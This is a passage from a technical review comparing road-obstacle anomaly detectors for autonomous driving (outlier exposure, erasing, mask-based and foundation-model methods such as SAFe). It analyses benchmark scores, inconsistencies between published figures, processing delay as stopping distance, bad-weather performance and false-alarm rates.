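The gains on Lost and Found are smaller than POC's, but the comparison is tougher for at least RbA and RPL, because their original training data already included both pasted objects and objects from a text-to-image generator. Liu and colleagues attribute the mixed results on RoadObstacle21 to its small obstacles, which differ in size from the ones they painted. In a separate test on RoadAnomaly21, clear-weather city scenes alone produced a little under half of the gain for RbA and RPL, and scenes with other weather and locations produced the rest.

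### Painted obstacles as test images

Painted obstacles also allow controlled tests, because the same types of object can appear in different surroundings. De Jorge and colleagues painted 25 types of object into images from Cityscapes, from Indian roads and from a dataset of night and bad-weather scenes. They also painted in familiar objects, so that a detector could not succeed just by telling painted objects from photographed ones. Mask2Anomaly, which was trained on pasted objects, had an AP of 93.9% on the Cityscapes images, 85.5% on the Indian roads and 72.8% on the night and bad-weather scenes. Because the object types stayed the same, De Jorge and colleagues attribute the decline to the surroundings.

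Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, painted unknown objects into Cityscapes images and measured how well 40 segmentation networks recognised them as unknown. The results correlated strongly with those on the real images in the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark. Painted images may therefore help engineers choose between networks, but miss and false-alarm rates could still differ on a real road.

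Better image generators will not necessarily paint better obstacles. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) found that stronger models, such as Flux and Qwen Image, are geared towards realistic objects that suit the scene, and tend to be worse at painting ones that do not belong. Ordinary inpainting with Stable Diffusion also often struggled with small objects, so the study enlarged the area around each one before painting it. Both weaknesses matter here because obstacles that a car must detect from far away are usually small and out of place.

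## False alarms and misses compared across methods

Chan and colleagues compared reconstruction methods with detectors that do not reconstruct the image when they launched the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark in 2021. Newer detectors have since outperformed every method they tested, but later comparisons mostly give summary scores, while the 2021 comparison also counts missed obstacles and false alarms. The benchmark's creators include developers of resynthesis, erasing, SynBoost and Maximized Entropy, so the comparison did not come from supporters of a single method.

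### Counts from the 2021 benchmark

The counts below are for RoadObstacle21, which has 388 obstacles in 327 images, at the most lenient overlap threshold (τ = 0.25). The benchmark lists the erasing method as "Road inpainting". Embedding density measures how unusual the features at each location are compared with those in Cityscapes. It uses a normalising flow, a reversible network that turns features into values with a known probability distribution.

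| Detector | Missed obstacles | Miss rate | False alarms | False alarms per image | False alarms per obstacle found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing | 79 | 20% | 580 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| SynBoost | 133 | 34% | 352 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Maximized Entropy | 136 | 35% | 151 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Embedding density | 145 | 37% | 10,972 | 34 | 45 |
| Largest softmax probability | 255 | 66% | 1,494 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Resynthesis (2019) | 286 | 74% | 743 | 2.3 | 7.3 |

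Erasing missed the fewest obstacles but raised almost four times as many false alarms as Maximized Entropy. It found 57 more obstacles but raised 429 more false alarms, or about 7.5 for each extra obstacle. An engineer who considers a miss more than 7.5 times as bad as a false alarm would therefore prefer erasing. The F1 score, which weights both errors equally, is 63.7 for Maximized Entropy and 48.4 for erasing.

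These counts also depend on the detection threshold, which the benchmark sets for each method by maximising pixel-level F1. At a lower threshold, Maximized Entropy might miss fewer obstacles without raising many more false alarms. It can catch 95% of obstacle pixels while flagging only 0.8% of the road, about 6,500 pixels per frame, whereas erasing has to flag 47.1%, about 380,000. But most obstacle pixels belong to large obstacles, so a lower threshold might still leave many small ones undetected.

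Erasing's lead over Maximized Entropy shrinks when the benchmark requires a better outline. At τ = 0.5, Erasing missed 131 obstacles and Maximized Entropy missed 177, but at τ = 0.75 they missed 240 and 247. Much of Erasing's advantage therefore comes from obstacles that it outlined only roughly. Its false alarms rose only from 580 at the most lenient threshold to 611 at the strictest. This means about 95% of the 611 patches were at most a quarter obstacle, so most were stretches of road rather than poorly outlined obstacles.

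The reconstruction methods had clearly higher AP than detectors adapted from image classification, but Chan and colleagues' description of them as clearly better does not fit every result for whole obstacles. Averaged over all values of τ, resynthesis had an F1 of 9.5 on RoadObstacle21, slightly below the 10.0 of ODIN, which was designed for classifying whole images.

On RoadAnomaly21, where objects can appear anywhere in the image, Maximized Entropy missed the fewest objects (32%) and raised the fewest false alarms (4.1 per image). Resynthesis missed 36% and raised 11.9 false alarms per image, while SynBoost missed 42% and raised 10.6. The erasing method was not evaluated on this dataset because it searches only the road.

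### Teaching a network to be unsure

Maximized Entropy won on RoadObstacle21 by using outlier exposure. Robin Chan, Matthias Rottmann and Hanno Gottschalk introduced the method in 2021, and it retrains a segmentation network with two goals:

known pixels: minimise −log p(correct class)

stand-in objects: maximise H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

The stand-in objects come from the COCO photo collection. Training now penalises confidently labelling one of them "road", which ordinary training does not do for unknown objects.

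Suppose a network initially gives a crate a 97% probability of being road and a 3% probability of being sidewalk, for an entropy of 0.19 bits. If retraining lowers the probability of road to 30% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 18 classes, entropy rises to 3.8 bits, out of a maximum of 4.25. Road is still the most probable class, so the label doesn't change, but a threshold on entropy now flags the crate. This only works if what the network learned from COCO objects generalises to the crate.

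The benchmark's developers and the erasing method's developers drew different conclusions from the results. The next table, taken entirely from the 2021 benchmark paper, gives F1 averaged over all values of τ.

| Detector | RoadObstacle21 AP | RoadObstacle21 F1 | Lost and Found NoKnown AP | Lost and Found NoKnown F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized Entropy | 85.1% | 54.2 | 77.9% | 55.0 |
| SynBoost | 70.3% | 40.4 | 81.8% | 53.0 |
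| Erasing | 52.6% | 40.2 | 83.0% | 56.9 |
| Resynthesis (2019) | 37.2% | 9.5 | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Embedding density | 0.8% | 2.4 | 61.7% | 30.8 |

Chan and colleagues conclude that stand-in objects are important for detecting anomalies and obstacles, but Lis and colleagues argue that such objects help only when the test obstacles resemble them. In their view, COCO objects prepare a detector well for the distinct, colourful items in RoadObstacle21 but less well for the lost cargo in Lost and Found.

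The scores do not fully support that explanation. Maximized Entropy's AP differs by only 7.2 points between the two test sets, while erasing's differs by 30.4. The ranking therefore changes more because of erasing's poor result on RoadObstacle21 than because of Maximized Entropy's result on Lost and Found. Road surfaces vary much more in RoadObstacle21, so they could explain this as well as the objects.

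A fairer test compares the same detector trained with and without outlier exposure. Yan and Elger list both versions of RbA, which flags regions that fit no known class.

| Test images | AP without | AP with | FPR95 without | FPR95 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 61.0% | 70.8% | 10.6% | 6.3% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 59.1% | 75.5% | 17.7% | 3.5% |
| Road Anomaly | 78.5% | 85.4% | 11.8% | 6.9% |

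Outlier exposure improved every score. The gain was largest on Static, whose anomalies, like the training outliers, are pasted objects. This fits the argument that resemblance to the training material matters. But a gain of nearly 10 points on the real lost cargo in Lost and Found shows that the benefit is not limited to objects that look like that material.

The stand-ins used in training also need not be real objects. NFlowJS covers parts of its training images with artificial patterns from a normalising flow and trains the network to assign all classes equal probability there. In Vojíř and Matas's 2023 table of benchmark results, it roughly matched Maximized Entropy on RoadObstacle21, with an AP of 85.6% against 85.1%, and beat it on Lost and Found by 89.3% to 77.9%. The two detectors differ in other ways, but a network can evidently learn to make uncertain predictions on lost cargo without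 training on photographs of other objects.

Mu and colleagues have a different objection to pasted COCO objects. They argue that these train a detector to respond to unusual texture, so it may miss a traffic cone or rubbish bin in the lane because both look like a normal part of the street. Their detector, LARAD, also trains on about 6,000 images in which such ordinary objects from Cityscapes stand on the road. Lis and colleagues similarly made practice obstacles from Cityscapes people, vehicles and signs, but for LARAD people also checked the images and removed implausible ones, such as those with floating objects.

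LARAD reaches an AP of 90.6% on RoadObstacle21, lower than the 93.3% that Mu and colleagues list for Mask2Anomaly, which trains on pasted outside objects. LARAD trains on conventional synthetic anomalies as well as the new images, so its scores do not show how much the new images contribute.

### One detector, several scores

Published scores for the same detector can differ by more than the gap between rival methods. The erasing method has at least three sets of scores on RoadObstacle21. Each row of the next table comes from one publication: the 2021 benchmark paper, the leaderboard scores that Vojíř and Matas listed, or the revised erasing paper.

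| Scores | Erasing AP | Erasing F1 | Maximized Entropy AP | Maximized Entropy F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark paper | 52.6% | 40.2 | 85.1% | 54.2 |
| Leaderboard in 2023 | 54.1% | 36.0 | 85.1% | 48.5 |
| Revised erasing method | 67.5% | 50.8 | 85.1% | 48.5 |

Both detectors have a lower F1 in the second row than in the first, although their average sIoU and PPV are identical in the two publications. SynBoost and resynthesis show the same pattern, so the leaderboard probably calculates average F1 differently from the 2021 paper.

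The third row reflects a change to the erasing method itself, including a newer feature-extraction network. The revised method scores 2.3 points higher than Maximized Entropy on F1 but 17.6 points lower on AP. Comparing its F1 of 50.8 with the 54.2 in the benchmark paper would wrongly suggest that it is behind on F1 too.

A detector's score can also drop sharply when the test set grows. JSR-Net's AP was 73.9% when its developers tested it on 105 daylight images, but 28.1% on RoadObstacle21, which contains those 105 images and 222 newer ones.

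A few difficult roads can lower AP this much because the benchmark ranks the pixels of all images together. For example, a detector could make no mistakes on 294 of the 327 images but, on the other 33, which show gravel, score a tenth of the road pixels higher than any obstacle pixel in the test set. Those 2.7 million road pixels would outnumber the 814,000 obstacle pixels, and AP would drop to about 13%.

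The benchmark's 30 practice images, whose labels are public, can also cause confusion. Yan and Elger report their obstacle scores on these images, while *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists scores from the private test set. The following detectors appear in both tables. DenseHybrid and PEBAL, like RPL, use outlier exposure.

| Detector | AP on practice images | AP on test images |
|---|---|---|
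| RPL | 96.9% | 85.9% |
| Maximized Entropy | 94.1% | 85.1% |
| DenseHybrid | 89.5% | 87.1% |
| SynBoost | 81.4% | 71.3% |
| PEBAL | 10.5% | 5.0% |

All five score higher on the practice images, and their order changes, with DenseHybrid moving from third to first. Yan and Elger's own detector had an AP of 93.2% on the practice images, but that is weak evidence of where it would rank on the test set.

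One paper can report scores on both the practice images and the test images. In Liu and colleagues' main table, which covers the test images of the obstacle track, RPL has an AP of 85.9% and their complete detector has 94.1%, an improvement of 8.2 points. In their tests of individual components, RPL has 96.91% and the complete detector has 97.7%, an improvement of 0.8 points. These tests almost certainly used the practice images, because 96.91% is exactly the figure that Yan and Elger report for those images.

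Some tables also seem to mix scores for the road with scores for the whole image. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, Mu and colleagues list an AP of 93.6% for PixOOD and 77.8% for LARAD, and attribute the gap to LARAD's difficulty with very small, isolated obstacles. But Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, give PixOOD only 40.6% on the same dataset. The higher PixOOD score probably covers only the road, since Vojíř and Matas, who also worked on PixOOD, score their detectors that way. If LARAD's score covers the whole image, the 93.6% and 77.8% come from different tasks.

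### Mask-based segmenters

Most of the leading detectors from 2023 onwards use networks that predict whole regions instead of classifying each pixel separately. In Mask2Former, the usual starting point, about 100 learned queries each produce a mask mᵢ, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and a probability cᵢ(k) for each class k. A simple anomaly score for pixel x is

S(x) = 1 − max over k of Σᵢ cᵢ(k) · mᵢ(x)

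On bare asphalt, the road query might have a mask value of 0.98 and a 95% probability for road, which gives a score of 0.07. On a crate, its mask value might drop to 0.20. If no other query's mask covers the crate well, the score rises to 0.81, so the crate's pixels can stand out as unknown.

Mask2Anomaly uses this kind of score, and RbA looks for regions that match none of the known classes. OoDDINO adds a second network that draws boxes around possible anomalies. It then predicts one threshold for pixels inside the boxes and another for those outside, so it can respond more readily to a suspicious object than to the rest of the road. Liu and colleagues added OoDDINO to both RPL and RbA, and their benchmark table also includes the older reconstruction methods.

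| Detector | Rebuilds the image | AP | FPR95 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSR-Net | yes | 28.1% | 28.9% | 11.0 |
| Resynthesis (2019) | yes | 37.7% | 4.7% | 8.4 |
| Erasing, original version | yes | 54.1% | 47.1% | 36.0 |
| SynBoost | yes | 71.3% | 3.2% | 37.6 |
| Maximized Entropy | no | 85.1% | 0.8% | 48.5 |
| RPL | no | 85.9% | 0.6% | 56.6 |
| RbA | no | 91.8% | 0.5% | 60.9 |
| Mask2Anomaly | no | 93.2% | 0.2% | 68.1 |
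| OoDDINO with RPL | no | 94.1% | 0.06% | 86.5 |
| OoDDINO with RbA | no | 94.5% | 0.05% | 89.9 |

At 95% recall, SynBoost wrongly flags about 26,000 road pixels in an average frame, so about 8% of the pixels it flags belong to an obstacle. OoDDINO with RbA wrongly flags about 400, which raises that share to about 85%.

Adding OoDDINO to RbA increased F1 by 29 points but AP by only 2.7. A plausible reason is that F1 depends directly on the cutoff between obstacle and road, which OoDDINO's thresholds control. On another test, RoadAnomaly21, F1 rose from 46.8 to 54.9, but AP fell from 90.9% to 85.6%.

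### Large pretrained models

Other recent detectors take their features from large models that trained on far more images than Cityscapes contains. SAFe, which Delić and colleagues presented in September 2026, works as follows:

1. Extract features with two networks pretrained by DINOv3, a method that learns from unlabelled images. One is a transformer, which relates distant parts of the image to one another, and the other is a convolutional network, which preserves more local detail.
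2. Use normalising flows trained on Cityscapes to estimate how probable the features z at each location are, given the known classes y:

   p(z) = Σ p(z | y) · P(y)

3. Bring the estimates from three sets of features to a common scale and add them. A low total means a high anomaly score.
4. Outline objects and surfaces with SAM3, a general segmentation model, and average the scores within each outline.
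5. Ask SAM3 to find road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation and sky, and give those areas the lowest score in the image.

The second step uses nearly the same idea as embedding density, which raised 34 false alarms per image in 2021. Better features probably explain much of the improvement. When Delić and colleagues kept the same convolutional design but replaced training on ImageNet labels with DINOv3, average AP on three validation sets rose from 51.9% to 68.7%.

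The last step can hide an obstacle if SAM3 includes it in the road. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, steps 4 and 5 raised AP from 60.4% to 81.3% but also raised FPR95 from 2.5% to 11.0%. Some obstacle pixels must therefore have ended up with very low scores.

Another way to remove false alarms is to use a vision-language model such as CLIP, which can compare part of an image with a written description. Yan and Elger look for gaps in the road area that Mask2Former finds, then use CLIP to compare each gap with descriptions of the 19 Cityscapes classes. If one description matches with more than 80% confidence, the gap gets an anomaly score of 0.05, and otherwise it gets 0.99. A car in the lane would therefore count as normal, so the method suits finding unknown objects but not checking that the path is clear.

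In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, He, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead train Mask2Former's image features to match CLIP's text features for the known classes, which suppresses false responses in the background. The final score combines these matches, CLIP's own comparison of image and text, and Mask2Former's confidence.

### Who leads, and by how much

SAFe has an AP of 95.5% and an FPR95 of 0.04% on RoadObstacle21, the best of the ten detectors that Delić and colleagues compare. Their comparison doesn't include MultiShiftSeg, a detector trained with generated anomalies, for which Mu and colleagues list 95.3% and 0.07%. The 0.2-point difference in AP is far too small to rank the two detectors, because AP can vary by more than that between training runs. When Vojíř and Matas trained DaCUP four times without its inpainting check, its AP on Obstacle Track+,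 which includes the same images, had a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

Even for established detectors, published scores can differ by a few points. Delić and colleagues report an AP of 95.1% for RbA, while Mu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues report 91.8%, presumably because the tables refer to different versions. SAFe leads RbA by either 0.4 or 3.7 points, depending on which figure is used.

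SAFe's result is relevant to the dispute over outlier exposure because SAFe trains without stand-in objects. UEM, which uses them together with an earlier generation of DINO features, reached 94.4%. Stand-ins can improve a detector, as they did with RbA, but a detector no longer needs them to compete for first place. However, DINOv3's vast training set probably contains many of the objects counted as unknown in the benchmark.

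Because AP on RoadObstacle21 is this high, harder test sets are better for comparing detectors. ISSU has its own training images from India, so it can also be used to test how a detector performs in an unfamiliar country. Delić and colleagues report the following scores for on-road obstacles in ISSU's still images. EAM and UNO are mask-based, like RbA.

| Detector | AP, trained on ISSU | AP, trained on Cityscapes | FPR95, trained on ISSU | FPR95, trained on Cityscapes |
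|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe | 95.8% | 93.8% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PixOOD | 93.1% | 92.3% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| RbA | 95.8% | 76.1% | 1.7% | 68.9% |
| UNO | 94.0% | 66.3% | 1.2% | 90.8% |
| EAM | 95.6% | 61.4% | 1.6% | 93.4% |

The mask-based detectors do as well as SAFe when trained on Indian roads but fail badly when trained only on Cityscapes. In the same paper, all three have an FPR95 of 0.5% or less on RoadObstacle21. Entrants to that benchmark may choose their own training data, so the versions tested there may have trained on more varied roads. Even so, a low FPR95 there does not guarantee reliable detection in another country.

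SAFe and PixOOD hardly lose any accuracy. Both rely on fixed features from large pretrained models, which probably explains most of their stability. On ISSU's video frames, which are harder, SAFe had an AP of 85.8% after training on Cityscapes, compared with 37.9% for RbA.

SAFe still produced many false positives on PANIC, where unknown objects can appear anywhere in the image. Its AP was 94.9%, but its FPR95 was 23.4%, although this was the lowest of the three detectors compared. SAFe is also much less reliable at separating individual objects than at finding obstacle pixels. On the version of RoadObstacle21 that labels every object separately, its AP was 66.7% when a detection had to overlap an object by at least half, and 41.7% when averaged over that and stricter overlap requirements.

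### Where the reconstruction methods stand

Neither Delić and colleagues nor Mu and colleagues includes a reconstruction method in their obstacle-track tables. DaCUP has the highest published AP of any reconstruction method on RoadObstacle21, at 81.5% in its original version and 83.6% with DINOv2 features. That is close to Maximized Entropy's AP and about 12 points below SAFe's.

Age explains part of the gap. Resynthesis, SynBoost, JSR-Net and the erasing method date from 2019 to 2021 and use segmentation and feature networks that newer ones have surpassed. But better features alone did not close the gap for DaCUP, where DINOv2 added only 2.1 points. PixOOD, which uses the same family of features and shares two developers with DaCUP, reached 88.9% without reconstructing any part of the image.

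## Speed, distance and weather in a moving car

The accuracy scores above don't account for how long a detector takes. The erasing method needs 6.9 seconds per frame. A car at 100 km/h travels 192 metres in that time, so it may well hit the obstacle before the detector reports it.

### Processing time as distance

Vojíř and Matas timed eight detectors on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, using sixty images of 1280 by 720 pixels. They give no time for the erasing method, but Lis and colleagues timed it on an A100, a much more powerful card, using images of 1920 by 1080 pixels. The last row shows the perspective-aware detector from 2022, which the same group timed on a V100 with images of that larger size.

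| Detector | Rebuilds the image | Card | Seconds per image | Metres at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing | yes | A100 | 6.9 | 192 |
| SynBoost | yes | RTX 2080 Ti | 1.62 | 45 |
| DaCUP | yes | RTX 2080 Ti | 0.80 | 22 |
| Resynthesis (2019) | yes | RTX 2080 Ti | 0.65 | 18 |
| Largest softmax probability | no | RTX 2080 Ti | 0.47 | 13 |
| Maximized Entropy | no | RTX 2080 Ti | 0.43 | 12 |
| JSR-Net | yes | RTX 2080 Ti | 0.09 | 2.5 |
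| Perspective-aware (2022) | no | V100 | 0.08 | 2.3 |

Rebuilding the image can be fast. JSR-Net, which does so, was the fastest of the eight detectors on the RTX 2080 Ti, while the two slowest, ODIN (3.85 seconds) and the Mahalanobis method (15.46 seconds), don't rebuild the image. Part of JSR-Net's lead probably comes from a lighter segmentation network, since even a detector that only reads off the largest softmax probability took 0.47 seconds.

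These times depend considerably on the hardware and the images. Chan and colleagues used an older card, a Quadro P6000, and some larger images. They measured 2.09 seconds for SynBoost, 1.43 for resynthesis and 1.07 for Maximized Entropy, which are 1.3 to 2.5 times as long as the times above. A 1920 by 1080 image has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 1280 by 720 one. If processing time grows in proportion, DaCUP would need 1.8 seconds for the larger image, during which the car would travel 50 metres.

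The delay can also be longer than one processing time. If a crate comes into view just after a detector has started processing a frame, and the detector handles one frame at a time, it must finish that frame before it can process one that shows the crate. In the worst case, the car therefore travels about 90 metres before SynBoost can detect the crate.

### Making the erasing method faster

Inpainting takes 6.7 of the erasing method's 6.9 seconds. Lis and colleagues describe their program as a proof of concept and suggest speeding it up by computing with 16-bit numbers, which modern graphics cards process faster, and by filling several patches in parallel. They also suggest replacing the segmentation network with a program that needs less computation and finds only the edges of the road.

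Even if the inpainting ran twice as fast, the delay would still be about 3.6 seconds, during which the car would travel 99 metres. The inpainting would have to run 67 times as fast to bring the total delay down to 0.3 seconds. The discrepancy network alone takes 0.2 seconds, more than twice JSR-Net's total, although it processes larger images. DaCUP saves time by running the same inpainting program only on regions already flagged as possible obstacles.

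Lis and colleagues also propose using the detector to search recorded, unlabelled video for unfamiliar obstacles, a task that doesn't require fast processing. These obstacles would then serve as training examples for another detector. Taking one frame per second from an hour of video gives 3,600 frames, which one A100 could process in 6.9 hours. If the detector raised 1.8 false alarms per image, as the original version did on RoadObstacle21, people would have to discard about 6,400 false alarms.

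### A crate at stopping distance

Braking at 0.8 g from 100 km/h takes about 49 metres. The camera must capture the crate from farther away than that, because the car also covers some distance while the image is processed. The next table gives the sum of the two distances and the size of a crate 30 centimetres wide and high in a Cityscapes image, using the focal length of 2,265 pixels from earlier.

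| Detector | Distance at which the camera must capture the crate | Width of crate | Area of crate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSR-Net | 52 m | 13 pixels | 173 pixels |
| Maximized Entropy | 61 m | 11 pixels | 124 pixels |
| DaCUP | 71 m | 10 pixels | 91 pixels |
| SynBoost | 94 m | 7 pixels | 52 pixels |
| Erasing | 241 m | 3 pixels | 8 pixels |

The crate's area in the image shrinks with the square of distance, so DaCUP has to find it from about half as many pixels as JSR-Net. Even these figures are optimistic, because they leave out the time the car needs to start braking and because the image sizes differ. Cityscapes images are 2,048 pixels wide, but the times for every method except the erasing one come from images 1,280 pixels wide. Shrinking the image to that width would leave only 39% of the crate's pixels.

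DaCUP's weakness with small, distant obstacles therefore matters well before the car is too close to stop in time. Beyond 60 metres, the crate fills less than half of one of the detector's cells, and at 71 metres it fills at most 35%.

Other detectors have the same difficulty. Chan and colleagues sorted the obstacles in RoadObstacle21 into eight groups by size and found that detectors covered large obstacles better than small ones.

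The 2022 detector uses its perspective map to distinguish a distant obstacle from a nearby leaf, but the map depends on the camera's angle, which changes when the car brakes or crosses a bump. With a level camera 1.5 metres above the road, a point 50 metres away lies 68 pixels below the horizon. Tilting the camera by half a degree moves the horizon by 20 pixels, which changes the estimated scale at that point by 29%. Lis and colleagues suggest correcting the angle during the drive, for example by tracking the road's vanishing point.

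### Snow, night and low sun

The original erasing paper includes a test on 55 frames from one scene during snowfall. Lis and colleagues warn that falling snowflakes can trigger false alarms and that a drop of water on the lens can hide part of the view. The outlier detection head in the next table was trained on street scenes with pieces of ImageNet photographs pasted into them. The erasing scores use the hand-labelled road.

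| Detector | AP, daylight | AP, snowfall | FPR95, daylight | FPR95, snowfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing | 85.4% | 54.6% | 1.8% | 11.1% |
| Outlier detection head | 70.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 54.0% |
| Resynthesis (2019) | 34.5% | 19.2% | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Softmax entropy | 26.2% | 2.9% | 10.9% | 60.9% |

The outlier detection head had the lowest FPR95 in daylight but was almost useless in snow. The erasing method also did much worse in snow, though it still ranked most obstacle pixels above most road pixels.

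The rebuilt image also made the most difference in snow. Lis and colleagues tested altered versions of their method on the same frames, this time using the predicted road. All values are AP.

| Version | Daylight | Snowfall |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.7% | 55.3% |
| Two copies of the photograph | 81.9% | 31.7% |
| Redrawing instead of inpainting | 69.9% | 53.9% |
| Without noise in the training images | 77.7% | 65.7% |
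| Without blur | 71.4% | 60.6% |

(The main part of the paper gives 80.5% for the version without blur in daylight.)

Inpainting added 23.6 points in the snow, compared with 2.8 in daylight. Redrawing the road from labels helped almost as much, even though the generator was trained on Cityscapes. Both gains are far larger than the earlier estimate of variation between training runs, but they come from one scene and one training run per version. Inpainting lowered FPR95 only from 13.7% to 10.8%. The noise and blur made the method more reliable on rough roads in daylight but worsened its results in the snow. Lis and colleagues conclude that no single remedy works for all unfamiliar conditions.

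Chan and colleagues compared more detectors by type of scene, and the table below gives their AP. The first seven rows make up the main RoadObstacle21 test set, and the last two are the separate night and bad-weather track. The snowstorm images in that track are almost certainly the 55 frames from the snowfall test, because erasing and resynthesis each have the same AP on both, which leaves 30 images for the night scenes.

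| Scene | Images | Erasing | SynBoost | Maximized Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey asphalt | 66 | 93.5% | 81.2% | 94.8% |
| Bricks | 39 | 93.5% | 89.8% | 93.9% |
| Gravel | 33 | 88.4% | 84.7% | 98.6% |
| Motorway | 30 | 83.1% | 53.8% | 64.3% |
| Dark asphalt after rain, with leaves | 47 | 77.0% | 89.3% | 96.9% |
| Sun reflecting off a wet road | 72 | 29.4% | 43.1% | 43.2% |
| Cracked road with snow beside it | 40 | 21.0% | 46.1% | 77.1% |
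| Night | 30 | 51.2% | 14.5% | 41.0% |
| Snowstorm | 55 | 55.3% | 46.4% | 30.5% |

Maximized Entropy leads on most of the main scenes, but erasing has the highest AP and component-level F1 at night and in the snowstorm. Its F1 scores there are still low, at 28.0 and 35.0. Erasing scores only 52.6% on the main set as a whole, largely because of cracked roads and wet roads in low sun. All three detectors failed on the reflections from wet roads, and such reflections are much more common in real driving than snowstorms are.

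These detectors date from 2021 or earlier, but newer ones are also less accurate in bad weather. In 2025, Xia and colleagues introduced ComsAmy, a benchmark that covers rain, night, frost, fog, blizzards and sandstorms, and reported that Mask2Anomaly did far worse in such conditions. On the generated street scenes of ClimaOoD, Liu and colleagues found that all four detectors they tested did worse in bad weather. The largest losses, 3 to 5 points of AP, came in tunnels and at night. These losses are much smaller than the 31 points the erasing method lost in real snow, but generated weather may leave out problems such as a wet lens.

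Roads in an unfamiliar country can lower AP more than these generated scenes do. RbA lost nearly 20 points on the Indian roads in ISSU.

### Following an obstacle through a video

A moving car's camera captures the same obstacle many times, so a detector that misses it once may find it in the next frame. These misses are not independent, however, because a grey box on grey asphalt is hard to see in every frame. If they were independent, Maximized Entropy's 35% miss rate on RoadObstacle21 would mean missing an obstacle in three consecutive frames only 4% of the time.

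Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, measured how steady detections are from frame to frame. They used four sets of recordings from Germany, India and China, including Lost and Found. For a clip of T frames, with A as the labelled obstacle pixels and Â as the flagged ones, their starting point is

VC = |(Â₁ ∩ … ∩ Â_T) ∩ (A₁ ∩ … ∩ A_T)| / |A₁ ∩ … ∩ A_T|

This is the share of pixels flagged in every frame, among those that the obstacle covers in every frame. The measure is strict: a detector that outlines a crate perfectly in four frames and loses it in the fifth scores zero for that clip. But a detector that flags the whole image scores 1. Rai and colleagues therefore calculate the same measure for the background and combine the two:

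VC* = 2 · VC_obstacle · VC_background / (VC_obstacle + VC_background)

The next table shows some of their results on Lost and Found, with VC* multiplied by 100. Maximum logit uses the largest raw class score at each pixel. They built their own methods, CC-SAM2 and HM2F-Video, on SAM 2, a general video segmentation model.

| Method | Uses video | AP | Component-level F1 | VC* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
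| Maximum logit | no | 10.4% | 44.3 | 52.1 |
| Mask2Anomaly | no | 15.0% | 41.3 | 48.9 |
| RbA | no | 43.0% | 7.5 | 36.5 |
| Mask2Former-Video | yes | 60.5% | 37.3 | 35.1 |
| HM2F-Video | yes | 54.0% | 34.7 | 32.4 |
| CC-SAM2 | yes | 57.8% | 14.7 | 54.2 |

Rai and colleagues conclude that ignoring time leads to inconsistent detections, but their results only partly support this. The video methods have higher AP, but two of the three shown here are less consistent than the maximum logit, which treats every frame separately. One reason may be that they trained both of their own methods on only two consecutive frames at a time. The single-image detectors also did much worse in this study than in others, so the gap in AP may overstate the benefit of video.

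A simpler approach is to keep a single-image detector and act only on alarms that persist for, say, three frames. This should remove many false alarms caused by snowflakes, which move between frames, but not those caused by manholes or cracks, which stay on the road as a crate does. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 5 metres while the 2022 detector processes the two extra frames, and 44 metres with DaCUP.

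### Checking an alarm with depth

Depth can remove the remaining false alarms because it distinguishes a flat manhole from a crate that rises above the road. Lis and colleagues describe earlier systems that use depth. One combines segmentation with obstacles found by a stereo camera, and two others are networks that learn from colour and depth together.

Stereo also gets weaker with distance. Two cameras a distance B apart see a point z metres away at slightly different positions in their images, and the shift is fB/z pixels. The road visible just above the top edge of an obstacle is farther away, so its shift is smaller. For an obstacle of height h and cameras at height H, the difference is

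Δ = (fB / z) · (h / H)

With f = 2,265 pixels, B = 0.2 metres and H = 1.5 metres, a 30-centimetre crate stands out by 4.5 pixels at 20 metres, 1.8 at 50 metres and 0.9 at 100 metres. An object 10 centimetres high stands out by 0.6 pixels at 50 metres.

Laser ranging measures distance directly and does not need daylight. Chan and colleagues also tested camera-only detectors on a set of small obstacles from India, recorded with both laser and camera. The set was deliberately difficult for the camera, with dim and blurred images. SynBoost had the highest AP, at 12.5%, but missed 1,009 of the 1,203 obstacles even at the most lenient overlap threshold. These results show how much a second sensor might contribute, but not how well a combined system would work. Three-dimensional test data are also scarcer than image data. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* analyses five image sets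 but only one three-dimensional set, *Spotting the Unexpected*.

Detection and false alarm rates also depend on how the car combines its sensors. Suppose a camera and a laser each detect 80% of obstacles and their misses are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor raises an alarm, it responds to 96% of obstacles but also to both sensors' false alarms. If it brakes only when both agree, it avoids most false alarms but responds to 64% of obstacles.

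### False alarms per hour

The benchmarks described here count false alarms per pixel, per image or per obstacle. A car maker also needs to know how often a car would brake needlessly on an empty road, but we can't calculate that rate from these scores. Maximized Entropy raised 151 false alarms in 327 images. At ten frames per second, the same rate would give about 16,600 an hour, but many would be repeat detections of the same crack or reflection, and the benchmark's roads are harder than most.

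Even a perfect result on RoadObstacle21 would reveal little about the hourly rate of false alarms. If an event does not occur in n independent trials, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A detector with no false alarms in 327 images could therefore still raise one in 0.9% of frames, or 330 an hour. The images come from only eight scenes, so they are not independent and the true uncertainty is larger. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark cannot certify a detector for real roads, which would need at least a larger dataset.

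Recordings of ordinary driving would answer the question more directly, and they need few labels because people have to check only the alarms. By the same rule, showing that a detector raises less than one false alarm in ten hours takes 30 hours of driving without a false alarm, or 3,000 kilometres at 100 km/h. At ten frames per second, those 30 hours contain 1.08 million frames. At the processing speeds above, JSR-Net would take 27 hours to process them on one card, and the erasing method would take 86 days.
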